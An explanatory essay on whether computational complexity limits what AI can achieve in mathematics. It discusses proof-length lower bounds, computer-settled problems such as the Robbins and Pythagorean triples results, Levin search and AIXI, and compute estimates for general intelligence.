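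Machines can also discover short proofs, but the programs that do so use proof systems that people designed to be stronger than resolution. Allowing a prover to introduce abbreviations also creates a new search problem. It can define infinitely many new variables, and the rules of extended resolution don't indicate that the useful ones describe moving one pigeon.

### What depends on P ≠ NP

Neither lower bound relies on an unproved assumption, and neither do the undecidability results of the 1930s. Much less is certain about propositional logic in general.

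The Cook–Levin theorem, from the early 1970s, shows that satisfiability is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. A program can quickly translate any such problem into a logical formula that can be satisfied exactly when the answer is "yes", so a fast method for satisfiability would solve all of these problems quickly. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every formula, but the theorem does not prove that P ≠ NP.

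| Problem | What is known | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether any given mathematical statement has a proof | No program can do it | None |
| Deciding Presburger sentences | Possible, but some sentences need more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps | None |
| Proving the pigeonhole principle by resolution | Exponentially long proofs | None |
| Deciding satisfiability quickly for every formula | No known method | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
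| Giving every propositional theorem a short proof | No known system | Impossible if NP ≠ coNP |

The last row concerns formulas that are true under every setting of their variables. Nobody knows whether any single proof system has a proof of manageable length for every such formula. NP ≠ coNP is the conjecture that no system does, and it implies P ≠ NP. Cook and Reckhow made the weaker conjecture that no conventional system does.

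They also pointed out that if P = NP, some program could determine, for any statement of set theory and any number n, whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Its running time would grow only as a fixed power of n. This would not contradict the undecidability results, because the user has to choose n.

### Rabin's argument

Rabin drew the consequences for AI in a talk at a congress in Stockholm, published as *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974). His argument, which Dean and Naibo quote, has the following steps:

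1. A general-purpose theorem prover has to deal with every sentence of some area, such as first-order logic, propositional logic or an elementary part of mathematics.
2. In such areas, some quite short sentences have no proof or decision procedure of practical length.
3. This happens "very often, perhaps even almost always".
4. The poor performance of theorem provers may therefore be inherent, whoever writes the program.

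For Presburger arithmetic, the second step follows from the theorem Rabin had proved with Fischer, if we set aside what counts as "short". For propositional logic, the second step was a conjecture and remains one. The third step goes further than the theorem, which guarantees a hard sentence of every large length but does not establish how many there are. Rabin called the conclusion a possibility and limited it to general-purpose provers, so a program that did well only on a selected part of mathematics would not refute him.

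### Dean and Naibo's premises

Dean and Naibo updated the argument in 2024, with three premises.

Their first premise is that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics, and that the complexity of deciding whether an arbitrary statement is provable accurately measures how hard it is to find proofs. Few mathematicians would dispute the first part. The second is more open to doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a later account written for mathematicians, Dean and Naibo claim only that complexity approximates the difficulty.

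One objection to the second part is that mathematicians look for informal proofs, which leave out many steps. Dean and Naibo accept that turning an informal proof into a formal one can take a lot of work, but argue that finding the informal proof is usually harder.

Their second premise is that the provability problem has high complexity. This has been proved for any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, because the problem is undecidable for such axioms.

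Dean and Naibo's third premise is that if a problem has high complexity, no computer that we can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of it. Modern AI hardware is no exception. Neural networks run on chips that perform many operations at once, but the number is fixed when the chip is made, so the chips speed up the computation by at most a constant factor. A machine that could add processors without limit might solve such problems quickly, but Dean and Naibo cite arguments that the laws of physics prevent anyone from building it.

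The second and third premises are strong, so the conclusion that open questions will stay difficult for AI depends on whether we can infer much about the questions mathematicians ask from results about all statements.

### From worst cases to real questions

Hard problems often contain easy special cases. Dean and Naibo mention one example, formulas in which every clause has only two alternatives. A clause such as "not P or Q" means that if P is true then Q is true, so a program can follow chains of implications and quickly determine whether the formula can be true. The three-pigeon formula is of this kind. With a third hole, each pigeon's clause has three alternatives and the shortcut no longer applies.

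A logical formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen on planning problems translated into logical formulas. One formula had nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and Rintanen's planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds without backtracking. The pigeonhole formula for 100 holes has only 10,100 variables, yet it belongs to a family on which resolution-based solvers take exponential time. The planner needed to find only one setting of the variables that satisfied its formula, whereas a pigeonhole formula requires a proof that no setting does.

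The mathematics people do may be another special case. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as a small part of all possible deductions, and leave open whether any purely formal property distinguishes it from the rest. People tend to choose statements that they can understand and connect with earlier work, and these may be more likely than random statements to have short proofs.

Selection also works in the opposite direction, because mathematicians quickly settle the easier questions they think of, and the famous open problems are those they have not been able to solve. The pigeonhole principle also shows that a natural and obviously true statement can be exponentially hard for a method that works well on much larger formulas.

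Dean and Naibo allow that an automated system could in principle settle a question as important as the Millennium problems, the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Their examples of significant open questions include the Riemann hypothesis. According to Alpöge, Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which implies the original. If the proof stands, it does not contradict any lower bound, because lower bounds concern infinite classes of statements. But it would be strong evidence that the complexity of a whole class is a poor measure of how hard the important cases are for machines. Dean and Naibo also argue that earlier automated successes had an unusually simple logical form, a claim that can be tested against the solved problems.

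### Gwern's reply

Some writers have applied complexity theory to AI beyond mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that designing greater intelligence probably gets disproportionately harder at each level, so AI would not improve itself explosively. In Gwern's reconstruction of the wider argument, most tasks that need intelligence belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Its rewards would therefore be only slightly greater, and the long-term consequences would be small.

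He disputes every step of the argument. Many tasks do not need an exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, although finding the shortest route is far harder. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse owner can mark the floor so that robots always know where they are. Better code and specialised chips can make a program many times faster without changing how its running time grows with the size of the problem.

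Small advantages can also add up. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, while world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2,882. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of single games but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An agent that is slightly better at each of many decisions may therefore win almost every contest.

Some of these replies answer the argument about proofs better than others. Approximation does not directly help, since a proof with one false step is invalid, although approximate judgements can still guide the search for a proof. The benefit of a faster machine depends on how quickly running time grows with the size of the problem, n. If running time is proportional to n^2, a machine a thousand times faster can solve problems about 32 times larger in the same time, but the gain in size is small when running time grows exponentially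 and almost zero for the hardest Presburger sentences.

Choosing the problem is more important in mathematics. A mathematician who cannot prove a statement may prove a weaker one or a special case, or introduce a definition that makes the original easier to prove, as Cook did with the pigeonhole principle. An AI system can do the same. But this doesn't give it an efficient method for every statement, so the lower bounds still rule out a machine that could settle every mathematical question given enough speed.

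### The same limits for people

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as electronic computers, and that it has no bearing on the differences between them. To outperform people, a machine would only need heuristics that are better than ours, even if they are imperfect. The bounds on proof length apply even more equally to people and machines. If the shortest proof of a Presburger sentence has more than 10^308 steps, neither can write it down.

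A logician who commented on Dean and Naibo's summary accepted that complexity will prevent AI from having godlike abilities. But he thought that people looking for an idea also do a kind of brute-force search, and he saw no particular reason why AI should not eventually match them. He thought hard problems would still take a lot of work, but that machines might do most of it.

People have general intelligence despite these limits, so the limits cannot show that machines will never have it. They do rule out some approaches to machine intelligence. A program confined to resolution will never find a short proof of the pigeonhole principle for large n, however powerful its computer, because resolution has none. The program would need a richer language and a way to find useful definitions in it, and no lower bound prevents a machine from learning to find them.

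## Open problems settled by mechanical search

Since 1996, programs with no learned guidance have settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer. In each case people first turned the question into a search that a computer could finish, so the results depended on their preparation and the search method as well as the speed of the machine.

### The Robbins problem

A Boolean algebra is any system that obeys the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Dean and Naibo list ten axioms for it. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations would be enough. If x + y stands for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", the equations are:

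1. x + y = y + x
2. (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
3. n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In ordinary logic, equation 3 means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is true. Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three equations, and Robbins asked whether anything else does. Neither he nor Edward Huntington, whose axioms had inspired the question, could answer it.

A group working on theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States took up the problem in the late 1970s. Steve Winker then found a way to simplify it, without using a computer. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, sets out Winker's results. A system that satisfies the Robbins equations is Boolean if it contains any of the following:

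- an element C with C + C = C
- elements C and D with C + D = C
- elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C)

Each condition is at least as easy to meet as the one above it. In a Boolean algebra they are all trivial to meet, because D can be zero, the element that stands for "false". The Robbins equations do not include a zero, and nobody knew whether they guaranteed one. After Winker's work, a program only had to find one suitable pair of expressions instead of deriving every law of Boolean algebra.

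William McCune wrote a prover called EQP, which derives new equations by replacing part of one equation with an expression that another equation makes equal to it. It uses unification to find where this is possible. EQP treats sums that differ only in order or bracketing as the same, which avoids much duplication, since a sum of five different terms can be written in 1,680 ways.

The heuristics were general settings that used no knowledge of Boolean algebra. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, they included limits on equation size and strategies for choosing the next equation. A size limit keeps the search manageable but may exclude the proof, so McCune had to try different combinations of settings. EQP found a proof after fourteen searches of several days each, which took about five weeks of processor time in total. The successful search took about eight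 days. Dean and Naibo report that it attempted 2,612,977 rewrites and produced 49,548 equations.

That search met the last of Winker's conditions. The 13-line proof that McCune published in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* meets the stricter condition C + D = C, with C = x + x and D = n(n(x + x + x) + x). In a Boolean algebra, x + x + x is the same as x, so the D that EQP found means "not (not x or x)", which is always false and therefore acts as a zero for C.

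By Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so a computer from 1986 would have been about 58 times slower. The successful run would have taken about 15 months on it, and all the runs together more than five years. Faster machines mattered largely because they gave McCune time for so many failed runs.

The *New York Times* reported that people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it. Bill Dubuque disagreed a few days later in a newsgroup post, *brute-force vs. intuition* (1996), arguing that exhaustive search fails in most of mathematics and gives no insight even where it works. His example was a theorem about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. If every element of a ring equals one of its own higher powers, the order of multiplication makes no difference. Theorem provers could prove this for small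 fixed powers, such as x^3 = x, but Nathan Jacobson's proof covers all powers because it uses a general theory of the structure of rings.

Dubuque predicted that pure brute force would never produce such a theory. He had no proof, but the Robbins result was weak evidence against his prediction, because EQP had searched for a single equation, in a language people had chosen and with a target Winker had supplied.

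### Colouring the Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a^2 + b^2 = c^2, such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue without making all three numbers in any triple the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

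A program can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Proving that no valid colouring exists for the first 7,825 means ruling out 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. A computer testing 10^18 colourings a second since the Big Bang would have had time to test every colouring of only about the first 118 numbers.

Heule and colleagues turned the problem into a logical formula in which each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses. "3 or 4 or 5" prevents all three from being blue, and "not 3 or not 4 or not 5" prevents all three from being red. They simplified the formula before starting the main search.

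| Stage | Numbers left to colour | Possible colourings |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers up to 7,825 | 7,825 | 4 × 10^2355 |
| Only numbers that belong to a triple | 6,494 | 8 × 10^1954 |
| After removing triples that cannot cause trouble | 3,745 | 2 × 10^1127 |
| After fixing the colour of 2,520 | 3,744 | 1 × 10^1127 |

The program can remove a triple if one of its numbers belongs to no other triple, because we can colour that number last and choose a colour that gives the triple both red and blue. Removing the triple may leave other numbers in only one triple, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The last row uses symmetry. Swapping red and blue turns any valid colouring into another, so the solver can assume that 2,520, the number that occurs most often in the formula, is red. This only halves the number of colourings to consider.

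Almost all of the remaining saving comes from working out the consequences of a partial colouring. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue as well, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. When these forced choices contradict each other, the solver can discard every colouring that contains the partial one. A contradiction that follows from 40 choices eliminates 2^3704 colourings.

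The method, called cube-and-conquer, uses two kinds of solver:

1. A look-ahead solver tries each colour for a number, follows the consequences and estimates which number would constrain the rest most. It then splits the problem on that number.
2. Repeated splitting produces a million partial colourings, or cubes, which together cover every possibility. Each cube fixes the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers.
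3. The look-ahead solver splits each cube again, giving billions of smaller cases in all.
4. A different solver takes the cases from each cube in turn. After every contradiction it works out which choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids them. It can reuse these clauses in later cases.

On five randomly chosen cubes, the combination was between 1.1 and 6 times as fast as the clause-learning solver alone. The rule for choosing where to split made more difference. Heule and colleagues estimated that the whole problem would take about 300,000 hours of processor time with the rule's standard settings. After they tuned the settings by hand, it took about 35,000 hours, or four years on one processor. They used 800 processors at once and finished in about two days.

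The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it in about 13,000 hours, and checking it takes about 16,000 more.

The search results also explain why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid colouring of the smaller numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, while 625 and 7,800 both have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour. But these facts about the four numbers came from the computation, and Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

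Dean and Naibo mention several later results from SAT solvers. One is that every set of 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, contains the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point of the set inside it. To get these results, people had to devise more sophisticated translations into logic.

### Old solvers on new computers

The colouring problem needed both a large computer and good solvers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) measured how much hardware and solvers each contributed to progress in SAT solving over about two decades. They ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and on a 2019 computer with Xeon processors running at up to 3 GHz. The test set contained 200 formulas from earlier solver competitions. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula.

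| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of recent solvers | 94 | 191 |

New methods on the old computer solved 94 formulas, slightly more than the 80 solved by old methods on the new one. Fichte and colleagues also counted every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved, and on that count the two combinations tied at 124. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

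On average, new hardware alone added 27 solved formulas and new methods alone added 41, but together they added 138. The faster computer therefore let the old solvers solve 27 more formulas and the recent ones 97 more, so the contribution of hardware depended on the method. Grasp solved only three more formulas after twenty years of improvement in computers.

Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style. His version of the procedure that Davis, Logemann and Loveland developed in the early 1960s solved six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer. But when a program simplified the formulas first, the older procedure solved 45 on the new computer, so a better method did not always make up for an older computer.

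The experiment covers one set of formulas, and a different set might have favoured the other side. It also leaves out an important part of hardware progress, because each solver ran without parallel processing. Heule and colleagues cut a four-year computation to two days by using many processors at once. Fichte and colleagues had no plans to repeat the test soon. They expected an open competition to encourage developers to adapt modern solvers to old machines, which would distort the comparison.

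### The Equational Theories Project

Mechanical search can also settle large numbers of small questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration that began in September 2024 and studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ∘, that combines any two elements into one and need not obey any particular law.

The participants took the 4,694 equational laws that use the operation at most four times and asked which laws imply which others. This gives 22,028,942 questions about pairs of different laws. For example, the law x ∘ x = y ∘ z implies x ∘ y = z ∘ w, since both sides of the second equation must equal x ∘ x. The commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, does not imply the associative law. If x ∘ y is the average of two numbers, swapping x and y never changes the result, but moving the brackets can: (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 4 is 2, while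 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 4) is 1.

The project had answered every question by 14 April 2025, with proofs in Lean. Counting each law's trivial implication of itself, 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false. Of the true ones, 10,657 needed a direct proof, and the rest follow by chaining implications together or reversing the order of the operation. Automated provers could prove a complete set of starting implications very quickly, and people wrote very few of these proofs by hand.

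A true implication always has a finite proof, which consists of substituting expressions into the first law until one side of the second turns into the other. Refuting an implication requires a magma that obeys the first law but not the second. A program can try different multiplication tables for small magmas, but there are 16 tables for two elements, 19,683 for three, about 4 × 10^9 for four and 3 × 10^17 for five, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. The participants therefore also searched special families, such as operations of the form x ∘ y = ax + by, which include the averaging example.

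These methods refuted the vast majority of the false implications, but perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to refute and formalise, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. People were therefore essential for only a tiny fraction of the individual answers, though they also invented the families that the programs searched.

The project also asked which implications hold for finite magmas. One such question, along with its mirror image, was still open when Bolan and colleagues wrote. They suspect that a finite counterexample exists, but most of their techniques do not work on this question.

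Other researchers have since reused the project's tools. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) studies the case where the operation is also associative. It uses the project's software to convert proofs found by the prover Vampire into Lean, which then checks the implications between laws, including some that need several laws as premises. The paper leaves other parts of the classification unformalised.

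### Brute force on simple statements?

Dean and Naibo discuss the Robbins and Pythagorean results because these might seem to refute the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult. They reply that both programs used refined forms of brute-force search, and that both problems have an unusually simple logical form.

The first part of this reply depends on a broad definition of brute force. Dean and Naibo apply the term to programs that generate and test more possibilities than a person could survey, without using the mathematical meaning of the problem. EQP and cube-and-conquer both qualify. But cube-and-conquer examined billions of cases, while a blind listing would have needed 10^1127, so the refinements account for almost all of its success. Heule and colleagues had also tuned it to the particular formula. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the search would probably have been impossible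 without this reduction in cases, and they ask whether anyone can explain why it worked so well.

They use "a simple logical form" to mean a statement that something exists which a program can recognise. If such a statement is true, a search will eventually confirm it. The Pythagorean result has this form because it states that every colouring fails for some n, and a program can check any given n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has a different form. Testing one number after another could refute it by finding a counterexample but could never confirm it. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same form as Goldbach's.

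The Equational Theories Project partly supports this distinction. An implication between two laws is false when no series of substitutions, however long, leads from the first law to the second. Searching through substitutions cannot establish that, but finding a finite magma that satisfies the first law and not the second can, and programs found many such magmas. At least 820 of the false implications hold in every finite magma, so participants refuted these with infinite magmas that have finite descriptions. Whether search can settle a statement therefore depends partly on whether somebody has thought of a suitable kind of object to search for.

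The Busy Beaver Challenge, which Bolan and colleagues compare with their own project, is a harder case for Dean and Naibo. Its participants proved that 47,176,870 is the greatest number of steps a five-state Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. They had to analyse about 180 million machines and show that many never halt, which is impossible to establish just by running them. So computer-assisted work has settled statements outside the simple form, although people had to supply ways of proving that a machine runs forever.

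A more basic problem with using logical form to predict what machines can prove is that any theorem can be put in the form Dean and Naibo count as simple. The Robbins question was originally about every system that satisfies three equations, but they count it as simple because we can restate it as the claim that a certain derivation exists. We can restate the Riemann hypothesis the same way if it follows from the accepted axioms. Dean and Naibo concede this and give two answers. One is that mathematical truth may be more than provability, but this is little help in predicting which proofs a machine will find. The other is that provers would face much greater practical difficulties with statements like the Riemann hypothesis.

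These difficulties have more to do with the axioms than with the form of the statement. EQP had only three equations to work from. Ordinary arithmetic also has the principle of induction: if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. This amounts to a separate axiom for each property the language can express. A prover has to choose which properties to use, and Dean and Naibo point out that no computable rule limits how complicated the necessary one might be. They add that even provers combined with machine learning had trouble when a proof needed a form of induction missing from their training libraries.

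## Estimates of how much computing would be enough for general intelligence

EQP and the SAT solvers each searched for a kind of object that people had chosen in advance. In the early 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that goes through every possible program, so no one has to make that choice. His result is the most exact version of the claim that enough computing power would suffice in principle. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much would be enough, based on how much calculation the human brain performs or how much evolution used to produce the brain.

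### Levin's universal search

Levin search applies to problems whose answers a program can check quickly, such as finding a proof or the factors of a number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as running all programs in parallel, with a fraction 2^(−l) of the time going to each program of l bits. An ordinary computer can do this in rounds:

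1. Set a budget of t steps for the round.
2. Run every program of up to log2 t bits, giving a program of l bits t × 2^(−l) steps.
3. Check anything that a program outputs, and stop if the answer is correct.
4. Otherwise, double t and start again.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. No program may be the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the budget.

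Suppose some 10-bit program would solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. A round needs at least 1,024,000 steps to give the program that much time, so it succeeds in the round with 2^20 steps. All the rounds together take about two million steps, and nobody has to know in advance which program will work.

If a program of l bits solves a problem in T steps, Levin search solves it in roughly 2^l × T steps. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. So if an unknown program could find satisfying settings for logical formulas of size n in time proportional to n^2, Levin search would also take time proportional to n^2.

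The drawback is that the factor is enormous even for short programs. A 1,000-bit program is as long as 125 typed characters, and its factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301. Each extra bit doubles the work, as in any blind search with a branching factor of 2, so a machine 1,000 times faster can only reach programs about ten bits longer in the same time.

On problems of practical size, Levin search would usually not reach the clever program. Suppose the clever program is 1,000 bits long and solves a formula in a million steps, while a crude 300-bit program that tries every setting takes 10^30 steps. The search would need about 10^307 steps to succeed with the clever program, but only about 2 × 10^120 with the crude one.

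Hutter's paper replaces the huge factor with a factor of 5. His algorithm starts from a precise specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, looking for any that show that another program gives the same results within a stated time limit. Another tenth goes on working out these limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80 per cent on running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If p is any program with such a proof, the total time for input x is at most

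5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven limit on p's running time, and c and d do not depend on x. But c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it includes a factor of 40 × 2^1001, or about 9 × 10^302. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous". His algorithm avoids a blind search through programs by making a blind search through proofs, which is the task that defeated the early theorem provers.

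### How learning reduces the factor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, saw in the 1980s that experience could reduce the factor 2^l. A program that reuses parts of earlier solutions has a short description for anyone who already has those parts. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this idea to language models that reason step by step. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up from training data D on a task with solution h is given by

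log speed-up = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the amount of information that the data and the solution share. If we count in bits, each shared bit halves the search. A solution that takes 1,000 bits to describe would leave a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, if the data supplied 950 of them.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that training compute could succeed where blind search fails. But the theorem assumes that a checker exists. It also describes the best possible learner, so it does not determine how much compute a real training method needs to extract those 950 bits.

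Achille and Soatto also show that the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that produced the data, so data from a simple process can provide only a small speed-up. They warn that a system with unlimited compute and no penalty for taking time could solve every checkable task by brute force without learning anything. They call such systems savants, and recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute instead of accuracy alone.

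### AIXI

Most of what people do cannot be checked quickly. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He proposes defining the general problem through an ideal agent called AIXI.

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts with no information about its world, so it considers every program q that would have produced all its observations so far. Each program counts as a possible world and gets the weight 2^(−l(q)), where l(q) is its length in bits. AIXI then follows the plan p that maximises

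Σ 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q)

where the sum covers all these programs and V(p, q) is the future reward that plan p would earn in world q.

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. A plan that earns 1 point only if the shorter program is correct scores 8 × 1 = 8. A plan that earns 10 points only if the longer one is correct scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI chooses it. If the next observation contradicts the 13-bit program, AIXI drops that program and changes its plan.

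No agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI over all computable worlds with these weights, although a specialised agent may do better in a particular world. But a computer of any size can only approximate AIXI, because no program can determine in every case what another program will eventually output.

Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only agent programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its reward, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives the costs:

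- about L^2 × 2^L steps at the start, to search through proofs of up to L bits
- about 2^l × t steps in every cycle after that.

If some program within these limits outperforms people, AIXItl will too, but it takes up to 2^l times as long. A one-megabyte program has about 8 million bits, so 2^l has about 2.4 million digits. Hutter thinks a direct implementation is possible only for toy environments, if at all.

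He also suggests that a fast version could be hard to derive from this short definition, because evolution may have stored a great deal of hard-won information in our genes that guides human reasoning. A machine could copy that information, but no short formula would produce it efficiently.

### Hardware to match the brain

Biological estimates give much smaller numbers. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making them because of his experience with computer vision in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would require two Newtons and three Einsteins.

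Moravec based his estimate on the retina, which detects edges and movement before signals reach the brain. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work and concluded that matching it would take 1 billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s.

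The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an earlier version of this estimate, and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

| Estimate | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | supercomputers by about 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cheap machines in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | a $1,000 computer in 2023 |

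Moravec's hardware forecast for 2010 was good, but strong AI did not arrive with the hardware. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec's reasoning also implied that the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of spiders, which they did not.

The estimates leave out the computing needed to find the right program. A computer as powerful as the brain could run a human-level program if somebody had one, but producing that program by training could take far more calculation than running it. Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP. If we treat Moravec's instructions as roughly equivalent to FLOP, the brain would need 32 years to do that much calculation on his estimate and 58 days on Kurzweil's. GPT-3 did not have general intelligence, so on Moravec's figure, 32 years of a brain's calculation was not enough with the methods of 2020.

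### Cotra's anchors and the evolution of the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She reduced this requirement over time to allow for better algorithms. She then projected the price of compute and how much developers would spend, to estimate when somebody could afford the training run.

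For the first part, Cotra used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", and weighted them by plausibility. Some assumed a model that performs about as much calculation as the human brain. The computing needed to train such a model depended on the length of the tasks it had to learn to plan, from seconds to years, because feedback on longer tasks takes more computing to obtain. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

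The largest anchor was the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals until humans appeared. The reasoning is that evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding of it, so a search on the same scale might produce it again. The usual figure is about 10^41 FLOP. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives 10^45, and Yudkowsky recalls a similar calculation from around 2006 that came to about 10^43, though he is unsure of the exponent.

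Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that the largest run it had assessed by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have run larger ones since. The table shows how long it would take to close the gap at two rates of growth in compute. Genewein and colleagues give 4 times a year as the recent rate for the largest runs, and 1.5 times a year as the rate from better hardware alone.

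| Compute used by evolution (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest run | Years at 4 times a year | Years at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 24 | 81 |
| 10^43 | 2 × 10^16 | 27 | 93 |
| 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 | 30 | 104 |

The fourfold rate cannot last 24 years. It depends on spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year, so by the end developers would have to spend about three billion times as much on a single run as they do now.

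The anchor may still be too high, since training a neural network uses the size and direction of each error, whereas natural selection depends only on which organisms survive and reproduce. It may also be too low, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their bodies and surroundings. We also can't tell from our own history how often the same amount of searching would fail, because only a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life would contain anyone to make the estimate.

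### Objections from Russell and Yudkowsky

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has objected that a faster machine running the wrong algorithm only reaches the wrong answer sooner. This is a good reply to the view that intelligence will appear once hardware matches the brain. It does not apply to Levin search, which checks every answer and so never gives a wrong one, though it would take too long to be useful. It also does not refute Cotra's calculation, which assumes a training method that improves with scale. Whether current methods will keep improving with scale for long enough to reach general intelligence is an empirical question.

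Yudkowsky's objection concerns the requirement itself. In his account, the date of general AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge.

Moravec could graph the first, but nobody has a graph of the other two. The brain is only one data point, and it was built by very different means. Yudkowsky points out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when we can supply 20 watts to a computer. He thinks comparing operations is equally uninformative, because brains and computers use them so differently.

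Yudkowsky also expects that a skilled enough builder could achieve human-level intelligence with less calculation than the brain uses. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate parallel work, but parallel units cannot always speed up a task whose steps depend on one another. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its calculations, so its software is unlikely to be close to ideal.

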